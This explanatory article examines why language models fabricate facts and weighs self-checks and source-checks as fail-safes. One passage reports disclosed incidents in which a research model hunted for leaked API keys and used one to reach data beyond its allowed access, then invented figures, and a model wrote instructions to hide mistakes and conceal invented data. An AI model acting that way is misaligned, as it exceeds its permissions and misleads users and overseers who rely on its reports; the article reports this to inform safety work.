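# Whether AI developers should build fact-checking into their models

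## What fabricated facts are and why models produce them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and find facts. Their answers are fluent and often correct, but some contain wrong dates, figures, quotations or references, stated as confidently as the rest. A fabrication is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It is commonly called a "hallucination", although the error has little to do with human perception.

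Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a small example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

One proposed remedy is an internal fail-safe that would check the system's answer before the user sees it. Whether developers should build one depends partly on which errors it would have to catch and what causes them.

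### How a model generates text

Models work with tokens, short strings of characters that may be a whole word or a piece of one. To answer a question, a model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds.

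Given the text "Albert Einstein was born on 14", a model assigns nearly all of the probability to "March", because that continuation appears often in its training text. If the sentence is about an obscure person instead, a date is still likely to follow "was born on", and the model still computes a probability for each candidate. The software draws one, and the sentence reads just as smoothly whether or not the date is correct.

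No step in this procedure looks up a fact. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, billions of numbers adjusted during training, which contain no list of facts with their sources. Developers can attach a search tool that adds its results to the text so far, but the model still generates its answer from that text by the same repeated prediction.

The training explains why the probabilities track fluent language better than truth. In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the parameters until the model's predictions fit a huge collection of text. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model receives only examples of fluent writing. Large models rarely get spelling and brackets wrong because these follow regular patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern that a model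 could use to predict them. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program could learn to tell a pet's date of birth from its picture.

### Three kinds of fabrication

The model had no document to work from, so it invented a plausible date for Kalai's birthday from memory. The same researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. DeepSeek placed the work at Harvard and Llama placed it at MIT, but Kalai finished it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. None of the three models had searched the web.

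A model can also misreport a document the user supplied. For example, a summary of a lease might give the notice period as 30 days when it is 60. The correct figure was in the model's input, so wider knowledge of the world would not have helped. Kalai and colleagues call errors that contradict the user's prompt "intrinsic" and errors that contradict the training data or the outside world "extrinsic". In their example of an intrinsic error, they asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials, and answers from two other chatbots went as high as 7.

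Models that work with tools can also invent data when they cannot reach a source. OpenAI disclosed cases of this on September 16, 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that one model needed company earnings data it could not retrieve, so it tried to use disposable email accounts and searched public GitHub repositories for leaked API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the model found and used an exposed key, still did not get the figures, and made them up. In a separate case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced instructions during its training to hide mistakes and to invent missing historical data without disclosing it.

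According to Constantin, all six incidents in that disclosure involved unreleased research models or training runs, so they do not show how often customers receive invented data. OpenAI has also tested for a milder form of the behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a model released that September, describes a test in which the model receives a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool does not work. The testers count how often the final answer omits this fact. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions it adds in its own products to prevent such deception, so the results are also weak evidence about everyday use.

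A fail-safe has to check for each of these errors differently. It needs an outside source to catch an invented birthday, but it can catch a misreported lease by comparing the answer with the lease itself. Data invented after a failed search may be the easiest to catch, because the system can keep a record of what its tools returned. If that record contains no earnings figures, a program can flag any that appear in the answer without knowing the true ones.

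### Why errors survive even perfect training data

Training text contains mistakes, and models repeat some of them. In a paper written with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI set out to show that a model would produce errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. To do so, they relate the problem of generating statements to the older and better understood problem of sorting statements into two classes.

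They start with a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. For birthdays, E is far larger than V, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. "I don't know" also counts as valid. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, assigns a probability to every statement in the set. Its error rate, e, is the total probability it gives to errors.

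Next they define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements come from the training text and are valid, while the other half are random errors. The task is to tell them apart. Any base model can serve as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an error otherwise. Let m be the share of test statements that this judge gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that

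e ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training text that the judge accepts and the share of the model's own output that it accepts. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because wherever a gap remains, scaling the probabilities of accepted text up or down would improve the model's fit to its training text. For birthdays, V/E is below one percent, so a base model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges them.

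The inequality follows from the judge's two kinds of mistake. The judge wrongly accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/E, so if it accepts a tenth of all the errors, they must make up more than a tenth of the model's output. It wrongly rejects a valid statement from the training text only if the model gives that statement a probability of 1/E or less. In a calibrated model, such low-probability statements make up about the same share of the output as of the training text. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of the output within that share, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest of that share must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality, and the factor of two offsets the half-and-half mix in the test.

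The value of m is large for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern separates the right answer from the wrong ones. For these facts, they draw on a statistical estimate that originated with Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches butterflies at random and records the species of each. The share of entries whose species appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet recorded.

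The same holds for facts in training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear there exactly once, then about 20% of birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text. A calibrated base model still produces dates for them. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once, called the "singleton rate", minus some corrections. One correction is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the bound is useful only for large training sets. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be raised much.

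In this result, the facts a model saw once in training serve mainly to estimate how many facts it never saw. People often shorten the result to "models get wrong the facts they saw once", which is slightly inaccurate, but the practical lesson is similar. A model can be relied on for Einstein's birthday, but not for the birthday of someone whose only trace is an obituary.

Some errors have other causes. Counting the letters in DEEPSEEK is hard for a model that receives the word as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right. Kalai and colleagues attribute the counting error to a weakness in the particular model, which a better model can overcome. However, even a better model cannot supply a birthday that its training text left out.

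### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Some researchers and journalists have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is true only of base models. Their counterexample is a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never fabricates, but it is a poor model of language. That is consistent with the inequality, which implies only that a model with no errors must have a large δ.

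Before releasing a base model as a chatbot, developers refine it in a second stage, post-training, which often makes it less calibrated. Charts OpenAI published in 2023 show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less so after it. A larger δ weakens the lower bound on the error rate. This permits a low error rate but does not produce one, and the model can just as easily become overconfident. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks encourage overconfidence, because their scoring gives no credit for "I don't know" and full marks for a lucky guess.

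OpenAI concludes in its post that models can avoid fabrication by abstaining, which means declining to answer or admitting that they do not know. This is true, but abstaining makes a model less useful. The database system above, for example, would be useless for most of what people ask. The theorem does not establish how much usefulness a developer must give up for a given reduction in errors.

It also leaves out much of what people mean by truth. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, makes this explicit for Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, on which the 2025 work builds. In that framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a correct one. The 2025 version is more flexible, since "errors" can mean plausible falsehoods, but it still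 counts a biography with one wrong date the same as one with ten. The theorem explains well why fabrication starts, but it can't be used to calculate how often any chatbot on the market fabricates.

### How often current models fabricate

Measured rates vary so much because studies measure different things. For example, in older results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The two models had similar accuracy, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many false answers.

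AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many topics, reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy. This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort settings. This does not mean that more than half of the models' answers are false. A model with a 59% rate that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly would give about 24 wrong answers and abstain on the other 16. Calculated the same way, the rates for the SimpleQA results above are about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

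Improving a model's accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily make it guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but it still guessed on most of the questions it could not answer. OpenAI's post suggests that limits may be easier for a weaker model to recognise. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little has to work out how far to rely on it. The four-point difference between Astra and Sol is only weak evidence for that suggestion, but it does not support the idea that fabrication disappears as models improve.

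OpenAI's factuality test in the GPT-6 Astra system card uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. The company removes identifying details, has the new model answer, and counts how often the answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated flagged errors significantly less often, with the largest gains at the fastest settings. It expects these error rates to be far higher than those in production, because the test consists of cases especially prone to hallucination.

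That warning is right. The test also misses errors that users didn't notice, such as a false date, because it relies on users to flag them. A fail-safe would be most useful for those errors. The comparison between models may also make the newer one look better than it is, if some of the conversations entered the test because the older model had failed on them. Neither this test nor AA-Omniscience measures how many of the factual statements in an ordinary day's answers are false, which is what a user would most like to know.

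### The five steps of a fail-safe

A fail-safe works on a draft, which is an answer the model has generated but the user has not yet seen. Designs vary widely, but a complete one has to do five things. A request for a short biography of a little-known chemist will serve as an example.

1. Decide whether to check. A biography is full of facts, while a birthday poem for the same chemist may need no check at all. A developer could leave this choice to the user or the business customer, or could run a check on every factual answer without anyone asking for it, which is checking by default.
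2. Isolate the claims. A claim is a single statement that can stand or fall on its own, such as one date, figure or attribution. "She was born in Leeds in 1931 and won two medals" contains three.
3. Gather evidence. A self-check uses only the model's own knowledge, repeated answers or internal signals; for instance, the system might ask for the birth year ten times and compare the results. A source check tests the claim against documents or databases outside the model. It depends on retrieval, the work of finding documents relevant to the claim.
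4. Reach a verdict. The checker, which may be the same model, another model or a simpler program, decides whether the claim passes. In a source check it tests for entailment: would the passage, if true, make the claim true? The checker can err by letting a false claim through, a miss, or by flagging a true one, a false alarm.
5. Act on the verdict. The system can correct the claim, delete it, attach a warning or abstain.

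Kalai and colleagues give some reason to think that a self-check can help, arguing that producing valid statements is in a sense harder than judging whether a statement is valid. This advantage disappears for arbitrary facts missing from the training text. A model trained on text that never gave the chemist's birth year cannot recognise the right one. At best, a self-check can reveal that the model has no settled answer, and only outside evidence can supply the year.

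Training a model to fabricate less is a separate remedy. It changes the model's parameters, and therefore its probabilities, before any user asks a question. Scoring rules that reward abstention work this way, by influencing what developers train their models to do. A fail-safe leaves the trained model unchanged and tests each draft answer. Developers can do both, but training requires work before release, while a fail-safe adds some work to every answer it checks.

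## Checking a draft with the model's own knowledge

A self-check can involve questioning the model about its draft, comparing several of its answers to the same question, or examining the numbers it computes as it writes. Each method relies on fabricated claims differing from correct ones in some detectable way, such as changing when the model answers again. These methods can catch many invented details, but they often miss falsehoods the model learned from its training text, because it can repeat those as consistently as it repeats facts.

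### Questioning the draft

Chain-of-Verification uses one model as both author and checker. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, prompt the model in four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. Given the user's question and the draft, it generates verification questions that test the draft's claims.
3. It answers those questions.
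4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The system then prompts the model for each person's birthplace. The model returns Chicago, Queens and Boston, and the rewritten list leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg.

The third step works best when the draft is not in the model's prompt. A draft that lists Clinton among people born in New York makes "New York" a more likely answer to the question about her birthplace. Without the draft, the answer depends on what the model learned in training, which was correct in this case. The wording of the question matters for a similar reason. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to answer yes to questions of the form "Was she born in New York?" whether or not the fact was true, so open questions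 worked better.

The original tests used Llama 65B, a Meta model from early 2023. In one set of 56 questions, the model had to name people in a given profession who were born in a given city. Without any check, 17% of the names were right. This rose to 29% when the model wrote and answered its verification questions in a single prompt that also contained the draft, and to 36% when it answered them in a separate prompt without the draft. Most of the gain came from deleting names. With the separate prompt, the average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of over a third of the right names, which is more than the "relatively small reduction" that the paper describes.

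The results for biographies were better. An automated fact-checker found support for 55.9% of the facts in the unchecked biographies. This rose to 60.8% when the model could see the draft while checking, 63.7% when it answered each question in a separate prompt, and 71.4% when it also compared each answer with the draft in an explicit extra step. This last method shortened the biographies from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. They still had roughly nine supported facts on average, but the number of unsupported facts fell from about seven to between three and four.

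These figures are too old to predict a current chatbot's error rate, but they show why such a check can work. Llama answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly, although only 17% of the names in its lists were right. Some errors in a long answer are slips that the model can correct when asked the question separately. For very rare facts, however, the search-based service Perplexity did better than Chain-of-Verification.

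### Comparing repeated answers

A second group of methods uses the randomness in how models generate text. If the software asks the model the same question several times, well-learned answers tend to stay the same, while invented ones tend to vary, as Kalai's three birthdays did.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) turned this into a score for each sentence of a draft. The system generates 20 more answers to the original request, then has a language model judge whether each one supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average over the 20 answers. If 15 of the 20 fail to support a birth date, for example, the sentence containing it scores 0.75. The method needs only the model's text, so customers can use it without access to the model's internals.

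To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators judged all 1,908 sentences and found 73% at least partly inaccurate. The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 out of 100 at finding the inaccurate sentences, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a checker flags most of the errors and little else. Random guessing would score 73.0 on a set with so many errors, which makes the result less impressive. SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages are more informative, because they correlated at 0.78 with human judgements.

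In the same experiment, the correlation rose to 0.86 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 extra answers with outside evidence, the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. Repeated sampling also multiplies the computing needed, although four samples did nearly as well as 20 in this test.

### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Repeated answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They put two answers in the same group if a language model judges that each entails the other, given the question.

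The system then calculates the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. The full method calculates p(c) from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses the share of sampled answers in group c.

Suppose a system asks ten times for the birth year of the little-known chemist. Nine answers give 1931 in various wordings and one gives 1913. With natural logarithms,

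H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33

Now suppose that the ten answers name four different years, with four, three, two and one answers each:

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

Entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to about 2.30, when all ten differ. An entropy of 1.28 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 3.6 answers, compared with 1.4 answers for the first case. A system with a cutoff of 1 would accept the first answer and flag the second. The developer has to choose the cutoff, and a lower one catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Entropy doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so if the chemist was born in 1913, the system would miss the error in the first case.

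Long answers need to be split into claims before they can be compared, because two biographies may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and, for each claim, generated questions that it would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

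The main tests used AUROC, a score that most later work on detection also reports. It is the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect checker gets 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while the same calculation without grouping averaged 0.69. That is a clear improvement, but the checker still ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round.

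Some false alarms come from how the method groups answers. In one case, the model said that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998. Two of three repeated answers gave that date, while the third said only "1998". Because the year alone doesn't entail the full date, the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### Reading the model's activations

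As a model processes text, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the text is false. It usually multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Developers set the weights by training the probe on examples labeled true or false.

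Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score every token as the model writes it. To train them, they collected long answers from several open models and had Claude search the web for each name, date and citation and mark it as supported or not. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly adjusts the model's parameters reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted for long text, scored 0.71. The web search is used only to label the training examples, so the finished probe runs without an outside source.

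A probe also adds very little delay. In the benchmarks of *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), the probe took between 1 and 7 milliseconds, while generating the answer took 4.3 seconds. But a probe needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model generally don't have, so it depends on the developer to build it more than any other self-check does.

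Accuracy is the main obstacle. When the best probe's cutoff was set so that it flagged 10% of the genuine names, dates and citations, it caught about 72% of the fabricated ones. If ten out of 100 such details were false, the probe would catch about seven of them but also flag nine of the 90 true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found the same problem with a probe that reads the activations of a second model as it processes the finished answer. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right, was 0.76 for all the tested models together, but 0.40 for the two that hallucinated in only about 10% of outputs. As models become more accurate, a checker has to improve to keep its warnings useful.

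Obeso and colleagues also used their probe to make Llama stop and abstain whenever a token's score was too high. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but reducing fabrications meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They concluded that the method was not ready for production.

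Published scores for these detectors may also be misleading. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on up to twelve open models and six datasets. Four of the datasets put both the right and the wrong answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a simple comparison of wording, with no access to any model, scored 0.98. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when retested on answers the model had written freely.

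Probes trained on labelled examples did better on a collection called HaluBench, averaging 0.88 across the twelve models, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. This result may overstate how well the probes detect errors, since the comparison of wording alone scored 0.77 on HaluBench. A probe trained on one collection also usually did much worse on another. The evidence suggests that activations carry some information about errors, but it does not yet support relying on a probe for subjects that its training examples left out.

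### Training the model to check itself

The methods so far add a check to a finished model, but developers can also train a model to do the check as part of answering. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do I Really Know?* with a method they call VeriFY.

The examples were built from 87,622 trivia questions with known answers. The model first answered each question. A larger model then wrote a verification question that approached the same fact from another angle, for example by rephrasing the trivia question or asking about something the fact implies. The original model answered the verification question without seeing its first answer, then answered the trivia question again. The larger model judged whether the first and second answers agreed. The example ended with the answer if they agreed and with an abstention if they didn't.

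Many of these records contained wrong answers that the model might learn. Altinisik and colleagues therefore kept the wrong answers in the text but excluded them from the training signal, so the model learned how to question an error without learning to produce it. After training, the model writes the whole check without help from the larger model, then gives the user a short answer or abstains.

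The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, as percentages of all test questions. It includes two alternatives: training the model to abstain on questions it had got wrong, and sampling several answers to each question and abstaining when they disagreed.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Trained to abstain | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 |
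| Repeated sampling | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 |

VeriFY cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered correct answers by a net of only 2.3 points. On 4.5% of all test questions, the trained model abstained where the original model had answered correctly, but newly correct answers made up for about half of that loss. Repeated sampling did almost as well on this model but much worse on some smaller ones. With Qwen2.5-3B, it reduced correct answers from 55.5% to 14.8%, while the same version of VeriFY left them at 52.2%.

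The gains were smaller on other kinds of question. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining two facts, the share of Gemma-2-9B's attempted answers that were correct rose from 44% to 54%, but the model declined about 18% of the questions it had been able to answer before. Developers would also need to prepare examples for each family of models, because Qwen models trained on examples from Gemma almost never abstained when they should have.

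Altinisik and colleagues argue that a model has to learn this behaviour in training, but one of their results complicates the claim. They put an unrelated question and answer between the model's draft and a repeat of the original question, to see whether the model would give the same answer again. With Gemma-2-9B, this kept only 78% of the model's correct answers, but 99.7% of the answers that remained were correct. A developer of a medical product might prefer that trade-off. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, only 80% of the remaining answers were correct, so the result may not carry over to other models.

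### When the model has learned a falsehood

The main objection to any self-check is that the model can make the same errors when checking as when writing. A model that has learned a false date will put it in the draft, give it again when asked separately, and repeat it if sampled ten times. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this criticism of Chain-of-Verification, warning that it may approve wrong answers without outside data, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

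*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives a medical example in which a multiple-choice question asks how to treat a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs when the options were reordered. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin was among the options. Repeating the question would expose Llama3-8B's error but make Llama3-8B-Instruct's error look reliable.

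They then tested four detectors on 16 older open models to see whether the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, or only stable answers from unstable ones. Over three sets of questions, the scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. Their conclusion that detectors find "consistency, not correctness" is a little too strong given those six. However, none of the four detectors separated right from wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On the same questions, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that a detector that measures how much activations vary across ten samples scored 0.27, far below chance, because the myths produced steadier activations than the true answers.

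Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in all 15 further samples. They tested Qwen and Llama models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Comparing samples therefore catches a shrinking share of the remaining errors as models grow, at least within these two families.

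Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because an error that never varies has an entropy of about zero. Probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the rest when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same set of questions. The objection is therefore not equally strong against every self-check, because activations can carry signs of an error that never appear in the answers, although these signs are weaker than for other errors.

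Using a second model as the checker also helps. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues fed each model's answers to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the two scores. This raised the range of scores for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. The gain may come more from the second model's knowledge than from its independence. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model from the same family raised the score from 0.83 to 0.87, and a large model from another family raised it to 0.88. A second model is still no substitute for a source, because both models will probably have learned any myth that is common enough on the web.

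VeriFY has a related weakness. Altinisik and colleagues kept a training example only if either the model's first answer was right and its second agreed, or the first was wrong and the second disagreed. They discarded cases where the model gave the same wrong answer twice, to avoid sending it conflicting signals. As a result, the model never practised on the errors that a self-check is most likely to miss.

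### Correcting errors of reasoning

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not improve their answers to reasoning problems when asked to review them without outside feedback. Their accuracy often fell because they replaced right answers with wrong ones. Some earlier reports of success had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, but a system doesn't have those answers when it responds to a real user.

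Huang and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict the results for Chain-of-Verification. They asked the model to review an answer it could see, whereas the better versions of Chain-of-Verification hide the draft from the model and ask it about single facts. Checking where someone was born is also simpler than finding a faulty step in an argument.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1 models learned to go back over their steps and revise them. It had trained them largely on problems with answers a program could check, so the outside feedback came during training instead of at the time of use. Longer reasoning helps with errors that more thought can fix, such as miscounting the letters in DEEPSEEK. It helps much less with facts the model never learned. OpenAI's o4-mini, also a reasoning model, still got most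 of the SimpleQA questions wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini made fewer errors because it abstained more often, but it did not answer more questions correctly.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found the same pattern in detection for two open reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On HaluBench, SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, scored only 0.52 and 0.64 on these models, while supervised probes scored between 0.77 and 0.87. These scores are close to those for ordinary models, so learning to reason did not make repeated answers a much better guide to the truth. The experiment did not ask the models to correct anything, so it provides no evidence about whether the 2023 finding still holds for current reasoning models.

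### Which fabrications a self-check can catch

Self-checks work best on slips, where the draft contains an error but the model gives the right answer to a direct question, as with Clinton's birthplace. The system can then both detect and correct the error. Self-checks can also catch many guesses about obscure facts, such as the chemist's birth year, if repeated answers disagree, but they can't supply the right answer.

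Errors about how real things relate to each other are harder to catch. Obeso and colleagues designed their probes to find invented details, so the probes may miss a false statement that one real chemist studied under another, which contains no invented name or date. Sampling several answers could still catch such an error if the model names a different teacher each time.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results suggest that when a model may have misreported a document, its internal signals are a poor substitute for comparing the answer with the document. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied passages, the probes that had done well on HaluBench scored about 0.47, no better than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table gives 0.78 for one that compares activations across ten samples, so it remains unclear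 whether internal signals can catch these errors.

Self-checks are most likely to miss falsehoods that the model learned in training. These include popular myths, mistakes that many websites have copied, and facts that have gone out of date since the developer collected the training text. A model trained before an election may name the previous office-holder in every sample, giving an entropy of zero. Only a more recent document can show that the answer is out of date.

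## Checking each claim against outside sources

Checking claims against outside sources can catch falsehoods that the model learned in training and claims that have become outdated since, if a good source exists and the system finds it. The check takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can make the system miss a false claim or flag a true one.

Researchers worked out the basic method between 2022 and 2024. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) had a model turn a finished draft into questions, searched Google for each one, and revised the draft where the evidence disagreed with it. When Google's PaLM model answered factual questions, these revisions raised the share of sentences that the evidence fully supported from 35% to 43%.

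*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies into statements containing one piece of information each and measured the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT. An average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 of these facts, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so one verdict per sentence would often mislead. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same two steps and the assumptions that every fact matters equally and that the source never contradicts itself. These assumptions suit Wikipedia biographies better than the open web.

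SAFE, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, extended the method to other subjects. According to *VERISCORE* (2024), SAFE extracts claims, rewrites them to remove vague references, and decides whether each one is worth checking. According to Metropolitansky and Larson's *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a model writes five Google queries for each claim, refining them as it goes, and keeps the top three results from each, for up to 15 results per claim. However, *VERISCORE* found that when SAFE decided which claims were worth checking, it also discarded some verifiable ones, which no later step could recover.

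### An invented biography

Suppose a user asks for a biography of the little-known chemist from the earlier examples, now with the invented name Edith Marlow. The model drafts four sentences:

> Edith Marlow was born in Leeds in 1931. She studied chemistry at Manchester, where she later became the first woman to run the department. In 1968 she and Ruth Kerr published a method for separating rare earth metals, and it won her the Harding Medal. Her quiet determination inspired many chemists.

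The first three sentences contain six claims. The fourth is an opinion that no document could settle, so the checker should leave it alone. If every step worked, the results might look like this:

| Claim | Best passage found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow was born in Leeds | "Marlow, a native of Leeds" | Supported |
| Marlow was born in 1931 | "Marlow was born in 1913" | Contradicted |
| Marlow studied chemistry at Manchester | "She took her chemistry degree at Manchester" | Supported |
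| Marlow was the first woman to run Manchester's chemistry department | "Only one woman had run the department before her" | Contradicted |
| Marlow and Kerr published a method for separating rare earth metals in 1968 | "Marlow and Kerr's 1968 paper on separating rare earth metals" | Supported |
| Marlow won the Harding Medal for this method | "Kerr received the Harding Medal for her work with Marlow" | Not found |

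The last passage has no information on whether Marlow shared the prize, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim. "Not found" means only that the search turned up nothing that settles whether the claim is true.

FActScore uses the same label for claims that its source contradicts and claims that its source doesn't mention. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from the search-based service Perplexity that their annotators had marked as unsupported. For 13 of them, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. For another seven, the evidence was that Wikipedia didn't mention the claim, such as a film role that appeared on neither the actress's page nor the film's. Three more were annotation errors. In one, Wikipedia did say that a man had worked for a newspaper, but on the newspaper's page instead of his own. A missing statement therefore counts against a claim only if the source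 covers the subject thoroughly and the search has looked in the right places.

### Splitting the draft into claims

A careless split might turn the claim about the department into "Marlow ran the department". The checker would pass that claim because it is true, and the false word "first" would still reach the user.

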